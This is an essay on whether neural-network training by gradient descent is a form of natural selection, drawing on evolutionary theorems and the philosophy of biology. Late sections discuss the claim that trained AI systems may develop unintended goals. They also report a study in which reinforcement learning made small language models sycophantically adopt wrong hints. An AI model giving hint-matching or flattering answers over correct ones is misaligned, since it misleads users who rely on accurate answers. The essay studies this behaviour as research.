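In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved a theorem of this kind for neural networks and tested it. Their program adds an independent random number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every parameter of a network. If the loss $U$ falls or stays the same, the program keeps the change. If the loss rises by $\Delta U$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta U}$ and otherwise restores the old network. A larger $\beta$ makes the test stricter. Physicists have used this rule since the 1950s to simulate particles, with $\beta$ as the inverse of temperature.

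As $\sigma$ becomes small, the parameters $x$ follow

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla U + \xi,$$

where $t$ counts the mutations tried and $\xi$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. This is gradient descent with a learning rate of $\beta\sigma^2/2$, plus noise. If the program kept every mutation, the average movement would be zero, so the drift comes entirely from the mutations it rejects. It rejects an uphill mutation with a probability of about $\beta$ times the rise in loss, and only half of all mutations are uphill, hence the 2 in the formula.

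When $\beta$ is infinite, the program never keeps a change for the worse, and the theorem takes a different form. The average step then has length $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about $0.4\sigma$, however steep the slope is. Whitelam and colleagues call this clipped gradient descent, though clipping usually shortens only the longest steps.

They tested the case of infinite $\beta$ on a network with 90 parameters that learned to reproduce a sine wave. Individual mutation runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it, with some discrepancy in the largest weights. The match improved with smaller mutations. By the end of the comparison, however, each mutation run had tried ten million mutations, while gradient descent had taken only a million steps.

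A deeper network, with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, gave the same result. Averaging the parameters of 100 runs produced essentially the same network as gradient descent. The correspondence failed when mutations were 1,000 times larger. In a test with finite $\beta$, the individual runs looked little like the path of gradient descent, and only their average matched it.

"Neuroevolution" here means mutating a single network, although the term usually refers to evolving a population of them. The separate runs never interact, and Whitelam and colleagues stress that the theorem needs no population. Still, the procedure is closer to selection than SGD is, because at each step the computer tests two versions of the network and keeps one. SGD reproduces the average outcome of these steps without comparing versions.

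Whitelam and colleagues compare their result to the proofs that a large enough neural network can represent any smooth function. Such proofs show what a method can do, but not how to solve a particular problem. Still, Whitelam and colleagues reason that if the average loss of many runs equals that of gradient descent, some runs must do better, so an algorithm that regularly resets the whole population to its best members might compete with gradient descent.

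### A model from population genetics

Whitelam and colleagues took their acceptance rule from physics. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, started from a model of adaptation by the population geneticists Gillespie and Orr. In this model, a well-adapted population's environment changes, and only a few possible mutations are then beneficial. Kucharavy and colleagues assume that each organism has a single copy of its genome, selection is strong, and new mutations are rare enough to spread one at a time.

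One class of algorithms tries random changes to a network's parameters, scores each change separately, and keeps the best. As the number of trials grows and the maximum size of a change shrinks, the chosen change provably converges to an SGD step computed on the same batch of data. This happens because the loss is nearly linear close to the current parameters. Its lowest point within a small distance is therefore in the direction of steepest descent, where an SGD step of the same length would end. With more trials, the best one falls closer to that point.

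The number of trials this takes grows very quickly with the number of parameters. The chance that a random direction lies within 30 degrees of the gradient is one in six with two parameters, about one in 3,500 with ten, and about one in $10^{31}$ with a hundred. Kucharavy and colleagues accept that a search can't realistically come that close with more than 100 parameters.

They argue that it doesn't need to. Large networks have many directions that reduce the loss, and SGD's own steps vary widely in direction. In a network of about 10,000 parameters that recognises handwritten digits, they found that updates from different batches of four images most often met at an angle of about 80 degrees. They then trained a similar network by trying 20 random changes per step, and it classified more than 60 per cent of the digits correctly after 800 steps.

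This shows that the search can train a small network, although SGD usually classifies well over 95 per cent of these digits correctly. It gives little support to the limit theorem, because 20 trials are far from the limit. In 10,000 dimensions, the best of 20 random directions typically lies about 89 degrees from the gradient, so nearly all of the movement is perpendicular to the gradient. Two random directions in that space are almost always within a degree or two of perpendicular, so SGD's updates, at 80 degrees to each other, are considerably more aligned than the random trials.

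Kucharavy and colleagues also used the comparison to reinterpret flat minima. A minimum is a setting of the parameters that no small change improves, and it is flat if the loss rises only slowly around it. Many researchers believe that SGD tends to find flat minima and that networks at flat minima do better on new data. Organisms at a flat fitness peak tolerate mutations, often because their genomes contain redundancy. By analogy, a network at a flat minimum would recognise its inputs by several overlapping features, so that damage to one does little harm.

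To test this, they trained networks on eight of the ten digits and then introduced the other two. The networks at flatter minima were more robust to corrupted images, as the analogy predicts, but they did no better on the new digits and didn't learn them faster. The test doesn't measure what engineers usually mean by generalisation, which is how well a network does on new images of digits it has already learned. The networks at flat minima had also been trained with smaller batches and with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Dropout alone makes a network rely on redundant features, so it could explain the tolerance to corruption even if flatness had no effect.

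### Lineages within a population

The theorems so far reduce the population to one parent, or to a parent and the mutants it is tested against. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) keeps the whole population and takes the limit in which both mutation and selection are slight in each generation. The result is the replicator equation with an added diffusion term, which spreads the population out. With a further drift term, equations of this type are a form of gradient descent in which the whole distribution of variants descends, rather than a single set of parameters.

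Grimmer's *Direct From Darwin* (2026) shows that parts of a population can follow gradient steps while the whole evolves by selection. It assumes that reproduction is asexual, that an organism's fitness doesn't depend on how common other variants are, and that mutation adds Gaussian noise with the same variance $\mu^2$ in every direction. In each generation, selection multiplies each genotype's share of the population by its fitness, and mutation then spreads out the resulting distribution.

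Because fitness doesn't depend on frequency, one can divide the population into groups, evolve each separately, and recombine them with each group weighted by its average fitness. This recovers the whole population exactly, whatever the division. Grimmer chooses groups whose genotypes follow a bell curve with mean $\phi$ and covariance matrix $V$. If a group is narrow compared with the scale on which fitness curves, one generation changes it to approximately

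$$\phi' = \phi + V\,\nabla\log F, \qquad V' = V + \mu^2 I,$$

where $F$ is fitness and $I$ is the identity matrix. The change in the mean is variance times slope, as in the Price equation, so the variance of the group acts as its learning rate.

A group that begins as one individual has no variance, so selection can't move it. If $\mu^2$ is 0.01, its variance is 0.01 after one generation and 0.02 after two, and it climbs faster and faster until it is too wide for the approximation. To prevent this, Grimmer follows only a random part of the group. A bell curve with a variance of 0.06 can be seen as many narrower ones, each with a variance of 0.05, whose centres are scattered with a variance of 0.01. Picking one of these at random shifts the mean by a random amount, which is a form of genetic drift, the change in a population that comes from chance alone. The variance $W$ of this random shift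 has to equal the variance given up, so

$$W = \mu^2 I - (V_{g+1} - V_g),$$

where $g$ numbers the generations. With $\mu^2 = 0.01$, holding the learning rate at 0.05 requires noise with a variance of 0.01. Lowering the rate to 0.04 requires 0.02, and raising it to 0.06 requires none. A rise to 0.07 in one generation is impossible, because a variance can't be negative. So when engineers lower the learning rate during training, as they usually do, a faithful simulation of evolution has to add noise.

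To fit SGD into this scheme, Grimmer lets the fitness function vary at random from one generation to the next. Each random sample of data acts as one generation's environment, and the logarithm of fitness is minus the loss on that sample. This makes the objection about correlated noise much weaker, because the whole group shares the same environment and its average genotype moves by the full SGD step for that sample. The extra drift is added to this step. SGD with the required noise is therefore the path that one lineage could take through an evolving population.

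The two steps agree closely only when the group is narrow. When the one-parameter network moved from 1 to 1.8, the learning rate was 0.05, the force 16 and the curvature of the loss 8. Selection on a group with a variance of 0.05 would have moved its mean by only $16/(20 + 8) = 0.57$, rather than 0.8, because the slope flattens across the width of the group. With a learning rate of 0.001, the two steps agree to within 1 per cent. Grimmer's full formula, which includes the curvature, is a damped version of Newton's method.

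His noise relation also allows a mutation rate of zero, in which case a constant learning rate needs no noise and ordinary SGD seems to qualify unchanged. But the simplified formula ignores the fact that selection reduces variance. In the same example, a group with an initial variance of 0.001 and no mutation would have only a ninth of that variance left after 1,000 generations, and its learning rate would have fallen by the same factor.

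### Why Adam doesn't qualify

Grimmer's conditions rule out Adam in its usual form. Adam scales each step partly by the gradient it has just measured, but a group's variance must be set before the part of the group to be followed and its gradient are known. Grimmer solves this by using the scaling from the previous step.

Momentum is a more serious problem. Adam keeps moving in the direction of its recent gradients even where the current gradient is zero, but a population there experiences no selection and can move only by drift. Grimmer therefore uses the past gradients to increase the population's variance in their direction. This strengthens the effect of a current gradient that agrees with the past ones, but a current gradient of zero still has no effect.

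He compared the two versions on the Rosenbrock function, a standard two-parameter test in which a narrow, curved ridge leads to a peak. Both reached the peak, while plain gradient ascent with noise mostly wandered at random. The narrow ridge forced it to use a learning rate of 0.000003, while the mutation variance was 0.0001. The altered version differs from Adam by more than a small correction. It multiplies Adam's momentum by a factor that would always be 1 in the original but averaged 0.91 in this test, with a standard deviation of 28. One test with two parameters can't show how the method would perform on a large network.

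Adam's failure shows that Grimmer's framework doesn't fit every optimiser, whereas Frank's law easily accommodates Adam's momentum as bias. Frank offered his law as a foundation for designing algorithms as well as comparing them, but Grimmer objects that it classifies algorithms without generating them. One can use it to identify an optimiser's force, metric, bias and noise, but not what kind of reproduction or mortality would produce the optimiser, or whether any would. Grimmer also objects that Frank adds noise without deriving it from genetic drift.

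He has similar complaints about the other theorems. In the scheme of Whitelam and colleagues, the learning rate could fall only if the "temperature" of the environment or the mutation rate changed on a schedule, which he considers an ad hoc addition to the biology. He finds the work of Kucharavy and colleagues more faithful to evolution, and relates their account of flat minima to the "survival of the flattest", in which high mutation rates favour robust genotypes over fitter but more fragile ones. But their result covers only plain SGD with a constant learning rate.

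Grimmer's conclusion is mainly for biologists, who can use fast optimisation methods to simulate evolution if they add the right noise. He suggests using this approach to study how animals might have evolved an innate grasp of physics. His conclusion doesn't imply that an engineer who trains one network has evolved a population, because the computer never runs the other lineages described in the mathematics.

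The division into groups is also a choice. One could instead follow single individuals, keeping $V$ at zero. Each lineage would then be a random walk with no selection inside it, and all the selection would take place between lineages, when one weighted them by fitness to reconstruct the population. The population's history would be the same as if each group had climbed the gradient, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn from the equations what selection acts on.

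## The view that training changes a network without selecting anything

These theorems involve rival mutants and lineages, but a computer training a network by SGD does not simulate any. Critics of the comparison with evolution conclude that training changes a network without selecting anything, much as growth changes an animal. If they are right, the question of what selection acted on has no answer for such a network.

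### Sorting a population or changing its members

Lewontin supplied the vocabulary for this objection. In *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, Levins and Lewontin (1983) call change in a collection transformational when the members themselves change. Stars evolve this way, each passing through the same stages from birth to red giant to white dwarf. Lamarck's account of the giraffe was also transformational, because he thought each giraffe stretched its own neck and passed on the gain. In Darwin's theory, which is variational, giraffes differ in neck length and the long-necked ones leave more young, so the average rises without any giraffe's neck having to change.

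The two terms of the Price equation divide change in the same way, with variational change in the selection term and transformational change in the transmission term. The SGD step from 1 to 1.8 falls entirely in the transmission term. SGD changed its only network, whereas no network changed in the imaginary population of 69 that matched this step.

SGD is only partly "transformational" in Levins and Lewontin's sense. They had in mind theories such as Freud's and Piaget's accounts of mental development, in which change unfolds from within through fixed stages and the outside world only starts or blocks it. In SGD the data determine every step, so the same initial network would end up quite different if it trained on other data. The objection can therefore rely only on the narrower point that SGD changes the network itself, and there are no proportions of different networks to shift.

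Levins and Lewontin also denied that living things develop by unfolding. A normal fruit fly grows about 1,100 light-receptor cells in its eye at 15°C but only 750 at 30°C. In some strains, a heat shock alters the veins of the wing only if it comes during one four-hour period. Order matters in SGD too. The one-parameter network reached 1.72 when it was trained on the example $x=2$, $y=6$ before $x=1$, $y=1$. In the opposite order it would have reached 1.8, because its output for $x=1$, $y=1$ was already correct at $\theta = 1$. A network in training is thus more like a growing fly than an unfolding star, and biologists don't say that natural selection acts on a fly's body as it grows.

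In their description of Darwinism, the causes of mutation are independent of the causes of survival, so the environment can eliminate a variant after it has arisen. SGD's changes aren't blind, because a single calculation supplies both the change and the reason for it. Each step moves the parameters against the gradient, the direction in which the network's error falls fastest. There is no later stage at which the environment could eliminate the change.

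### Selection as repeated copying

Levins and Lewontin thought that the evolution of organisms was the only known historical process with the variational form. Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001) disagreed in *A general account of selection*. They wanted a definition of selection that would cover biological evolution, the immune system and operant learning, in which the consequences of a behaviour make it more or less frequent, without being so general that it was empty. Their definition requires repeated cycles of replication, variation and interaction with the environment, in which the interaction causes some variants to replicate more than others.

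The immune system is an example of selection outside evolution. The body makes cells that carry different antibodies, and those whose antibodies bind to an invader divide more. Their descendants vary a little, and the cycle repeats. This all happens within the lifetime of one organism, which contains the cells being selected.

SGD has the interaction, since the network processes data and makes errors. It also has copying, because engineers usually train large networks by putting copies of the same network on many processors. Each copy calculates a gradient from its own share of the data, then the system averages the gradients and updates every copy in the same way. But the copies are identical and none leaves more successors than another, so this replication involves no variation.

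Hull and colleagues also call their three processes incredibly wasteful and credit the waste with producing complexity and novelty. SGD doesn't build many networks and discard nearly all of them. This is weaker evidence against extending their account to SGD than the lack of variation is, because they describe waste as a feature of their three cases but don't list it among the elements of selection. SGD also produces complex networks without such waste, so waste can't be the only route to complexity.

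### Learning that fails the test

Justine Kingsbury's *Learning and Selection* (2008) applies a version of this definition to learning. Her subject is proper function, or what a thing is for. A heart has the function of pumping blood because ancestral hearts that pumped well helped their owners reproduce. The philosopher David Papineau had proposed that learning is also a kind of selection, so learned beliefs could get functions in the same way.

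Kingsbury distinguishes selection from sorting. Waves grind soft rocks into sand sooner than hard ones, so a beach comes to consist of harder rocks, but a rock's hardness isn't *for* surviving the waves. The rocks have no descendants, so no rock is hard because hardness helped its ancestors. Selection needs copying, which she allows to be inexact. She gives three conditions that a copy B of an original A must meet:

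- B has some properties in common with A.
- A causes B to come into existence.
- For some of those shared properties, B would lack them if A had lacked them.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for copying. Last week's food gave her the energy to get this week's food, and the two meet all three conditions, but this week's food is not a copy of last week's.

A pigeon learning to peck a button for food may be a case of selection, with its pecks as the things that multiply. Another possible case is a gardener who tries two varieties of tomato, keeps the better one, and grows it in more acid and less acid soil. The more acid soil gives better tomatoes, and adding nutrients improves them again. Each successful hypothesis gives rise to modified versions, so the hypotheses seem to form lineages. But the final hypothesis becomes a belief and survives without reproducing.

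One could instead count each spring's planting as a copy of the last, but successive plantings come from the same standing belief, just as two red blood cells come from the same marrow without one descending from the other. Kingsbury accepts the case as possible selection, because her own heart is also only indirectly related to her mother's. She still thinks that much learning does not qualify. For example, someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France after reading it has not tried out rival capitals and kept the most useful one.

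SGD resembles this last case more than the pigeon's. When a network trains on a sentence about Paris, the gradient moves its parameters towards completing that sentence correctly, without trying any rival networks. One could object that rivals were present because the network already gave some probability to "Madrid", and Kingsbury grants that testimony sometimes decides between hypotheses a person already had in mind. On this view, however, the rivals are possible outputs competing within the network, rather than competing networks.

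Her conditions on copying are easier for SGD to meet. The parameters after a step closely resemble those before it, exist because of those earlier parameters, and would have been different if the earlier ones had been. The successive states of a network could therefore count as a lineage. But this lineage doesn't branch. Each state has exactly one successor, so none can leave more offspring than another.

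In *Learning and Selection Processes*, the philosopher Marc Artiga (2010) replied to Kingsbury by defending the view that some, but not all, learning works by selection. He accepts that people don't acquire language by selection and that a lion cub can learn to hunt by watching its elders before it has ever tried. But he considers operant conditioning a selection process, which gives the conditioned behaviour a function of its own.

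Even if SGD isn't selection, the parts of a network could get functions from another source. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued that a belief can derive its function from the mechanism that produced it. Artiga uses her example of the chameleon. Natural selection favoured a device that matches the skin to the surface beneath it, so even a colour that no chameleon has worn before has the function of hiding the animal. A feature that SGD builds might likewise get its function from the training procedure, which engineers designed to reduce the loss. The procedure and the people who chose it would then explain what the feature is for, without any competition inside the network.

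### Populations that are Darwinian by degrees

A definition with a strict cutoff may exclude too much, since biology has many intermediate cases. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treated being Darwinian as a matter of degree. *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, 2020) gives Godfrey-Smith's minimal definition of a Darwinian population: a collection of causally connected individuals that vary, whose variation leads to differences in how much or how fast they reproduce, and whose offspring resemble them to some extent because of the parents' causal role. Populations that meet this definition differ in, for example, how faithfully their members inherit traits and how far success depends on those traits instead of luck. Selection can explain how new traits originated in populations that score high on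 these measures, but may explain only how common existing traits are in populations that score lower.

Godfrey-Smith's account of reproduction also includes what he called formal reproduction, in which a parent passes on its form but no material. Prions, misfolded proteins that make normal proteins misfold in the same way, are an example. So being made of numbers doesn't prevent a network from reproducing.

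Some training methods do fall within this definition. In population-based training, engineers train several networks in parallel and periodically overwrite the worst with copies of the best. Suppose four one-parameter networks have parameter values of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, and higher values perform better. Replacing the lowest with a copy of the highest raises the average from 1.3 to 1.45. If a round of SGD then adds 0.1 to each, the average reaches 1.55. The Price equation attributes 0.15 of the total increase to selection and the 0.10 from SGD to transmission.

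A single network isn't even a marginal Darwinian population, because a population of one has no variation and no differences in reproduction.

### Selection without reproduction

Several philosophers have argued that the minimum should not require reproduction. Frédéric Bouchard's example is the quaking aspen, which can spread by sending up new trunks from a shared root system. One such tree may cover over 100 acres and live for thousands of years. Bouchard argued that it succeeds by persisting and that fitness should be defined by persistence. Papale answers that new trunks come from old ones and can differ from them, so the trunks do reproduce.

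Bourrat (2013) went further in *From survivors to replicators*, using simulations to show that natural selection can occur among entities that neither reproduce nor inherit anything. The rocks on the beach would qualify. Suppose 500 are hard and 500 are soft, and each year the waves destroy a tenth of the hard rocks and half of the soft ones. After five years, about 95 per cent of the remaining rocks are hard. After 50 years, fewer than three rocks remain on average. The proportion of hard rocks rises, but the rocks run out before any could accumulate improvements.

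Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, say that most defenders of reproduction's importance already accept this weak kind of selection. These defenders deny that it can build complex adaptations such as eyes, and Bourrat agrees that building them requires some form of reproduction.

Mathieu Charbonneau's *Populations without Reproduction* (2014) claims that even complex adaptations can evolve without reproduction. He divides reproduction into multiplication, which makes new members, and inheritance, which makes them resemble earlier ones. A population, he argues, needs only the results of these processes. New members must replace those it loses, which he calls generation, and the effects of past selection must carry over, which he calls memory. Reproduction is one way to achieve both.

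His thought experiment uses artificial bacteria that can't divide. A researcher exposes them to a poison, counts the survivors of each type, records the proportions in a spreadsheet and synthesises a new batch in those proportions, so no bacterium in the new batch has a parent in the old one. If half the first batch is resistant, and 80 per cent of the resistant type survive against 20 per cent of the other, the second batch is 80 per cent resistant and the third 94 per cent.

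Papale accepts most of this and restates Lewontin's conditions. Minimal natural selection needs memory and variation that affects fitness. Selection that can produce adaptations also needs regeneration, meaning any process that maintains the population's size. His preferred real example is an animal together with its microbes. If newborn animals pick up microbes from a common pool to which the whole previous generation contributed, no newborn combination of animal and microbes has particular parents. The biologist Ford Doolittle and his colleagues take a related view of processes such as the nitrogen cycle, which can persist while the microbe species that carry out its steps are replaced.

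Zhang and Li reject these cases. They argue that the synthetic bacteria didn't evolve from the earlier batch, because the researcher cut the biological link between them. They compare the population to a swimmer who can't count as good because other people under the water control every movement. They also argue that an animal and its microbes don't share a fate closely enough to be a unit of selection, because a mutation that kills the animal leaves most of its microbes able to live elsewhere. They limit these conclusions to biology and leave cultural evolution open.

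The philosopher Justin Garson argues that selection in the brain can work by persistence. In a newborn mammal, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre and compete until all but one have withdrawn. Garson argues that outlasting a rival can give the surviving connection a function, even if it doesn't reproduce. He requires that the members of a group affect one another's chances of lasting, which excludes rocks that last longer only because they are harder. A hard rock doesn't wear down its neighbour, whereas an active nerve connection weakens its competitors.

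### Whether SGD meets the weaker conditions

The spreadsheet experiment closely resembles CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that samples parameter vectors around a best guess. After each round, CMA-ES discards the old vectors and uses their scores to update the distribution from which it samples new ones, so no new vector has a particular parent. The distribution plays the same role as the spreadsheet. By Charbonneau's and Papale's standards, this is natural selection. Someone who extended Zhang and Li's argument beyond biology would say that it isn't, so whether evolution strategies count as natural selection depends largely on whether reproduction is necessary.

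This makes little difference for SGD. If the population is the network, it has only one member, so there are no others for it to outlast. Arthur in effect counts the network's successive states as the members when he says that SGD stays longer near good parameter values. But these states never exist at the same time, so there are no shares for selection to change, and Papale's conditions concern variation among the members of a population.

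The parameters are a more promising choice of population. There are billions of them, they differ from one another, and they change only slightly at each step, which gives them a kind of memory. But no parameter disappears or multiplies during a step, so each has a fitness of one and the selection term is again zero. Engineers sometimes prune a network by deleting its smallest parameters, which would be selection by persistence, but pruning is a separate operation from SGD. A penalty on large weights comes closer, because it can push some connections so near to zero that they have no effect, much like a nerve connection that withdraws.

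So plain SGD doesn't meet the definition even if reproduction isn't required. Each state depends on the last, which resembles heredity, but SGD has no set of variants that exist together and do better or worse than one another.

A defender of the transfer can call this a quarrel about words, since an SGD step is the average result of selection on tiny mutations. But a shared average doesn't settle whether there are competing interests, which is what made biologists ask about units. The gene variant in the house mouse could spread while it sterilised mice, because it got into more than half of the offspring. Nothing like this can happen among the parameters in a small SGD step. If $g_i$ is the gradient for parameter $i$, the step changes the loss on the current batch by approximately

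$$\Delta L \approx -\eta \sum_i g_i^2.$$

To first order, each parameter's update in gradient descent lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. With a learning rate of 0.01 and gradients of 3 and −4, the updates to two parameters lower the loss by 0.09 and 0.16. The step may still raise the loss on other data, but no parameter benefits from that increase. Groups of parameters that could each perform the same function might compete in a way that single parameters don't, which is the best reply to the view that training selects nothing.

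### The evolution analogy in arguments about AI risk

The difference between sorting and changing also appears in a dispute about AI safety. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue by analogy with natural selection that training an AI system towards a goal doesn't give it that goal. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, but many people use contraception without regret. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems trained by gradient descent to develop aims their developers didn't intend.

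In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope objected, much as CuriousApe11 did, that this compares the wrong processes. Evolution built brains that learned from their own rewards during life, and what a person learned didn't change the genome. SGD, by contrast, acts directly on the network that does the thinking. To repeat what happened in evolution, an AI developer would have to create a second learner inside the first, leave human values out of the second learner's objective, let it do vastly more of the optimising than the first, and never intervene.

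Natural selection can influence what people think only through how many descendants they leave. When Whitelam and colleagues trained a network of 7,489 parameters, each gradient step corrected every parameter separately, while each mutation was kept or discarded as a whole. An unwanted habit can therefore survive natural selection for a long time if it reduces the number of offspring only slightly, whereas SGD changes the parameters behind any behaviour that raises the loss.

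This view weakens the analogy with natural selection, but it doesn't show that SGD produces the right goals. SGD corrects only errors that appear in the training data, and two networks with different aims may behave identically on that data. Some AI systems also reason at length before they answer, and this reasoning is a faster process inside the trained network, somewhat like learning during a lifetime. But developers can train on the reasoning directly, while natural selection has no such access to a person's thoughts.

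Another proposal is that selective breeding is a better comparison than evolution. Developers choose the data and rewards, much as breeders choose which behaviour to encourage, and dogs became friendly to people through such breeding. The comparison is better in one respect, because a person sets the standard in both cases, but training still has no population. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* puts it, breeders choose which of their animals will reproduce, so they need a population of animals that differ. Anyone who rejects the comparison with evolution because SGD has no population should reject the one with breeding for the same reason.

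The researcher Steven Byrnes defended a modest use of the evolution analogy in a reply to CuriousApe11. He agreed with the criticism but added that others, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, give learning during life a smaller role, and he thought Yudkowsky and Soares were closer to their view. If genes specify more of the mind directly, evolution has more in common with training, though it still works by selecting among people. Byrnes also thought evolution was a perfectly good example of how a system trained with a reward doesn't necessarily adopt the goal of maximising that reward or even know what the reward is, though he wrote that other examples would do as well.

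This defence works because the general point doesn't depend on how the optimiser makes its changes. One case in which a process selected for one thing and produced creatures that want another shows that this can happen. But we can't infer from it how often it happens under SGD, which corrects parameters directly and never has to choose between whole organisms. We would need to know that frequency to make a confident forecast about AI systems, and the evidence has to come from trained networks.

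## The view that selection acts on outputs and circuits inside training

According to the fourth view, selection acts on the answers a network produces and the computations inside it, so a network trained alone can still produce or contain a population. A network that produces text can give many different answers to one question, and partway through training it contains several half-formed ways of computing them. Some of these gain influence as training continues and others fade. The claim that training selects nothing, by contrast, treats the network as the only member of its population.

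### Answers as a population

Engineers usually train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a large collection of documents. In post-training, engineers shape how it answers people. Much of this stage is now reinforcement learning, in which a program scores sampled answers and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies the Price equation to reinforcement learning.

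Each member of their population is a prompt paired with one possible answer. The pair's share is the probability of the prompt times the probability that the model gives that answer. Its fitness is its share after an update divided by its share before. This is the same ratio $w_i = q_i'/q_i$ as before, so the Price equation follows by the same short derivation. The only assumption is that no pair goes from zero to positive probability. Language models satisfy it because the softmax function gives every answer a positive probability.

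Suppose that a model answers a question in one of four ways, and an update raises the probability of correct answers:

| Answer | Share before | Fitness | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and flattering | 0.30 | 1.6 | 0.48 |
| Correct and plain | 0.20 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| Wrong and flattering | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Wrong and plain | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

Flattering answers rise from 40 to 52 per cent of the total, although the reward did not depend on flattery, because 60 per cent of the correct answers flatter the user, against 20 per cent of the wrong ones. The covariance of fitness and flattery is 0.12, which equals the whole change.

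The transmission term is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, which Soubki and colleagues call an output-level trait. A fawn may be slower than its parents, but a flattering answer contains the same words whichever version of the network produces it. The term can be nonzero for traits inside the network, because an update can change how the network represents the same text.

The obvious objection is that nothing is copied. The computer discards the sampled answers after each update and generates new ones from the parameters, so no answer descends from an earlier one. The parameters persist between updates and fix the probability of every answer, much as the spreadsheet did in Charbonneau's thought experiment with synthetic bacteria. The answers therefore meet Gardner's criterion, which requires only that shares grow or shrink, but not the definition of Hull and colleagues, which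 requires replication. It is also debatable whether possible answers form a real population.

### Selection of a trait and selection for it

In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober drew a distinction that helps describe the flattery example. He used a child's toy in which balls fall through a stack of trays whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. Only the smallest balls reach the last tray, and in this toy they are all green. There is selection *of* green balls, because they end up at the bottom, but selection *for* smallness, because small balls get through whether or not they are green and large ones don't.

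In the example, there is selection for correctness and selection of flattery. The Price equation doesn't distinguish between them, because its selection term is a covariance, which is the same whether a trait causes success or merely accompanies it. Determining whether the trait is a cause requires changing it alone and seeing whether fitness changes.

Soubki and colleagues call flattery in a case like this a hitchhiker trait. In genetics, a gene variant hitchhikes when it spreads because it sits close to a favoured one on the same chromosome. Their best biological example is Dmitry Belyaev's breeding of silver foxes, which began in 1959. He selected only for tameness, and within a few generations some foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

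Their other example, the long-tailed widowbird, is less suitable. In 1982 Malte Andersson trimmed the tails of some males and glued the feathers onto others. Lengthening the tails raised mating success, which is evidence of selection for long tails, at least as far as mating goes. Soubki and colleagues instead treat the long tail as a sign of fitness that doesn't itself cause success.

### Three tests on small models

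Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation on a table instead of a neural network, so that every term was known. The table listed 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, or 8,192 pairs. Each pair had a hidden quality, which alone determined its chance of a reward, and some pairs had a trait that was either more or less common among high-quality pairs. They trained the table with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several actions for each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

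Over 2,000 updates, the trait increased when it correlated positively with quality and decreased when it correlated negatively, and the Price equation reproduced both curves. A trait that no pair had could not appear, just as a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero. Because the researchers built the table so that the trait had no effect on the reward, this is a clear case of selection of a trait without selection for it.

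A real language model has too many possible answers to list, so the researchers estimated the selection term from samples. They drew answers from the model before an update, calculated each answer's probability before and after the update, and took the covariance between the ratio of the two probabilities and the trait. They tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with about half a billion parameters. The model answered arithmetic questions with four options, and each prompt included a hint, such as a remark that someone else had suggested option D. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In different runs the hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, and a control run had no hints. Each run lasted 100 updates.

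Soubki and colleagues then measured sycophancy on 512 questions with wrong hints. They took how often the model chose a wrong option when the hint named it, and subtracted how often it chose that option when the hint named a different wrong one. The difference is 0 if hints have no effect and 1 if the model always gives the hinted answer. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time ended up giving the hinted answer almost every time. Hints hardly affected models trained on hints that were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, or without hints. The final Price estimate, averaged over three runs, was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

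The pattern makes sense, because a random guess among four options is right 25 per cent of the time and a hint is worth copying only if it does better. But this makes it doubtful that sycophancy was a hitchhiker in Sober's sense. An individual answer earned its reward by being correct, whether or not it matched the hint, so among answers there was selection for correctness and only selection of agreement. Among habits, however, there was selection for copying, because copying hints that were right 90 per cent of the time usually earned the reward. Soubki and colleagues define a hitchhiker as a trait that the reward doesn't explicitly target, a definition that covers both cases.

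The evaluation also shows that we can infer little about causes from "fitness" here. Every hint was wrong, so any answer that agreed with it would have earned no reward. These answers still became more probable, so their fitness was above one, even though no reward had ever favoured them. This happened because the model computes them with the same parameters that produced rewarded answers to other questions.

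In their last test, Soubki and colleagues studied traits inside a network using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a larger model, on school-level word problems for 20 updates and followed 15 of its 32,768 features. At the start, five of these features were associated with correct answers, five with wrong answers, and five controls with neither. They scored each feature on an answer by its highest activity anywhere in the text.

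The researchers measured the features at one layer and trained only the layers after it, so the features' activity on a given text couldn't change and the transmission term was zero by design. Features associated with correct answers generally rose, and those associated with wrong answers generally fell. The Price estimates of the change per update had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes and a slope of 1.02. Both figures exclude the five controls.

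When Soubki and colleagues repeated the experiment with every layer trainable, transmission became important for some features. Its average size was 55.2 per cent of the average observed change for features associated with correct answers, but only 2.1 per cent for those associated with wrong ones. For one feature associated with correct answers, selection over the first three updates raised the average score by about 0.10, because the model gave more answers in which the feature was active. Transmission lowered it by about 0.15, because the feature became less active on the same texts, so the average fell by about 0.05. The first estimates for these updates depended on as few as six effective samples out of 512, so the researchers checked them with fresh samples, which confirmed that the two terms had opposite signs. Engineers don't usually freeze half of a network, so selection alone won't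 account for internal traits in ordinary training.

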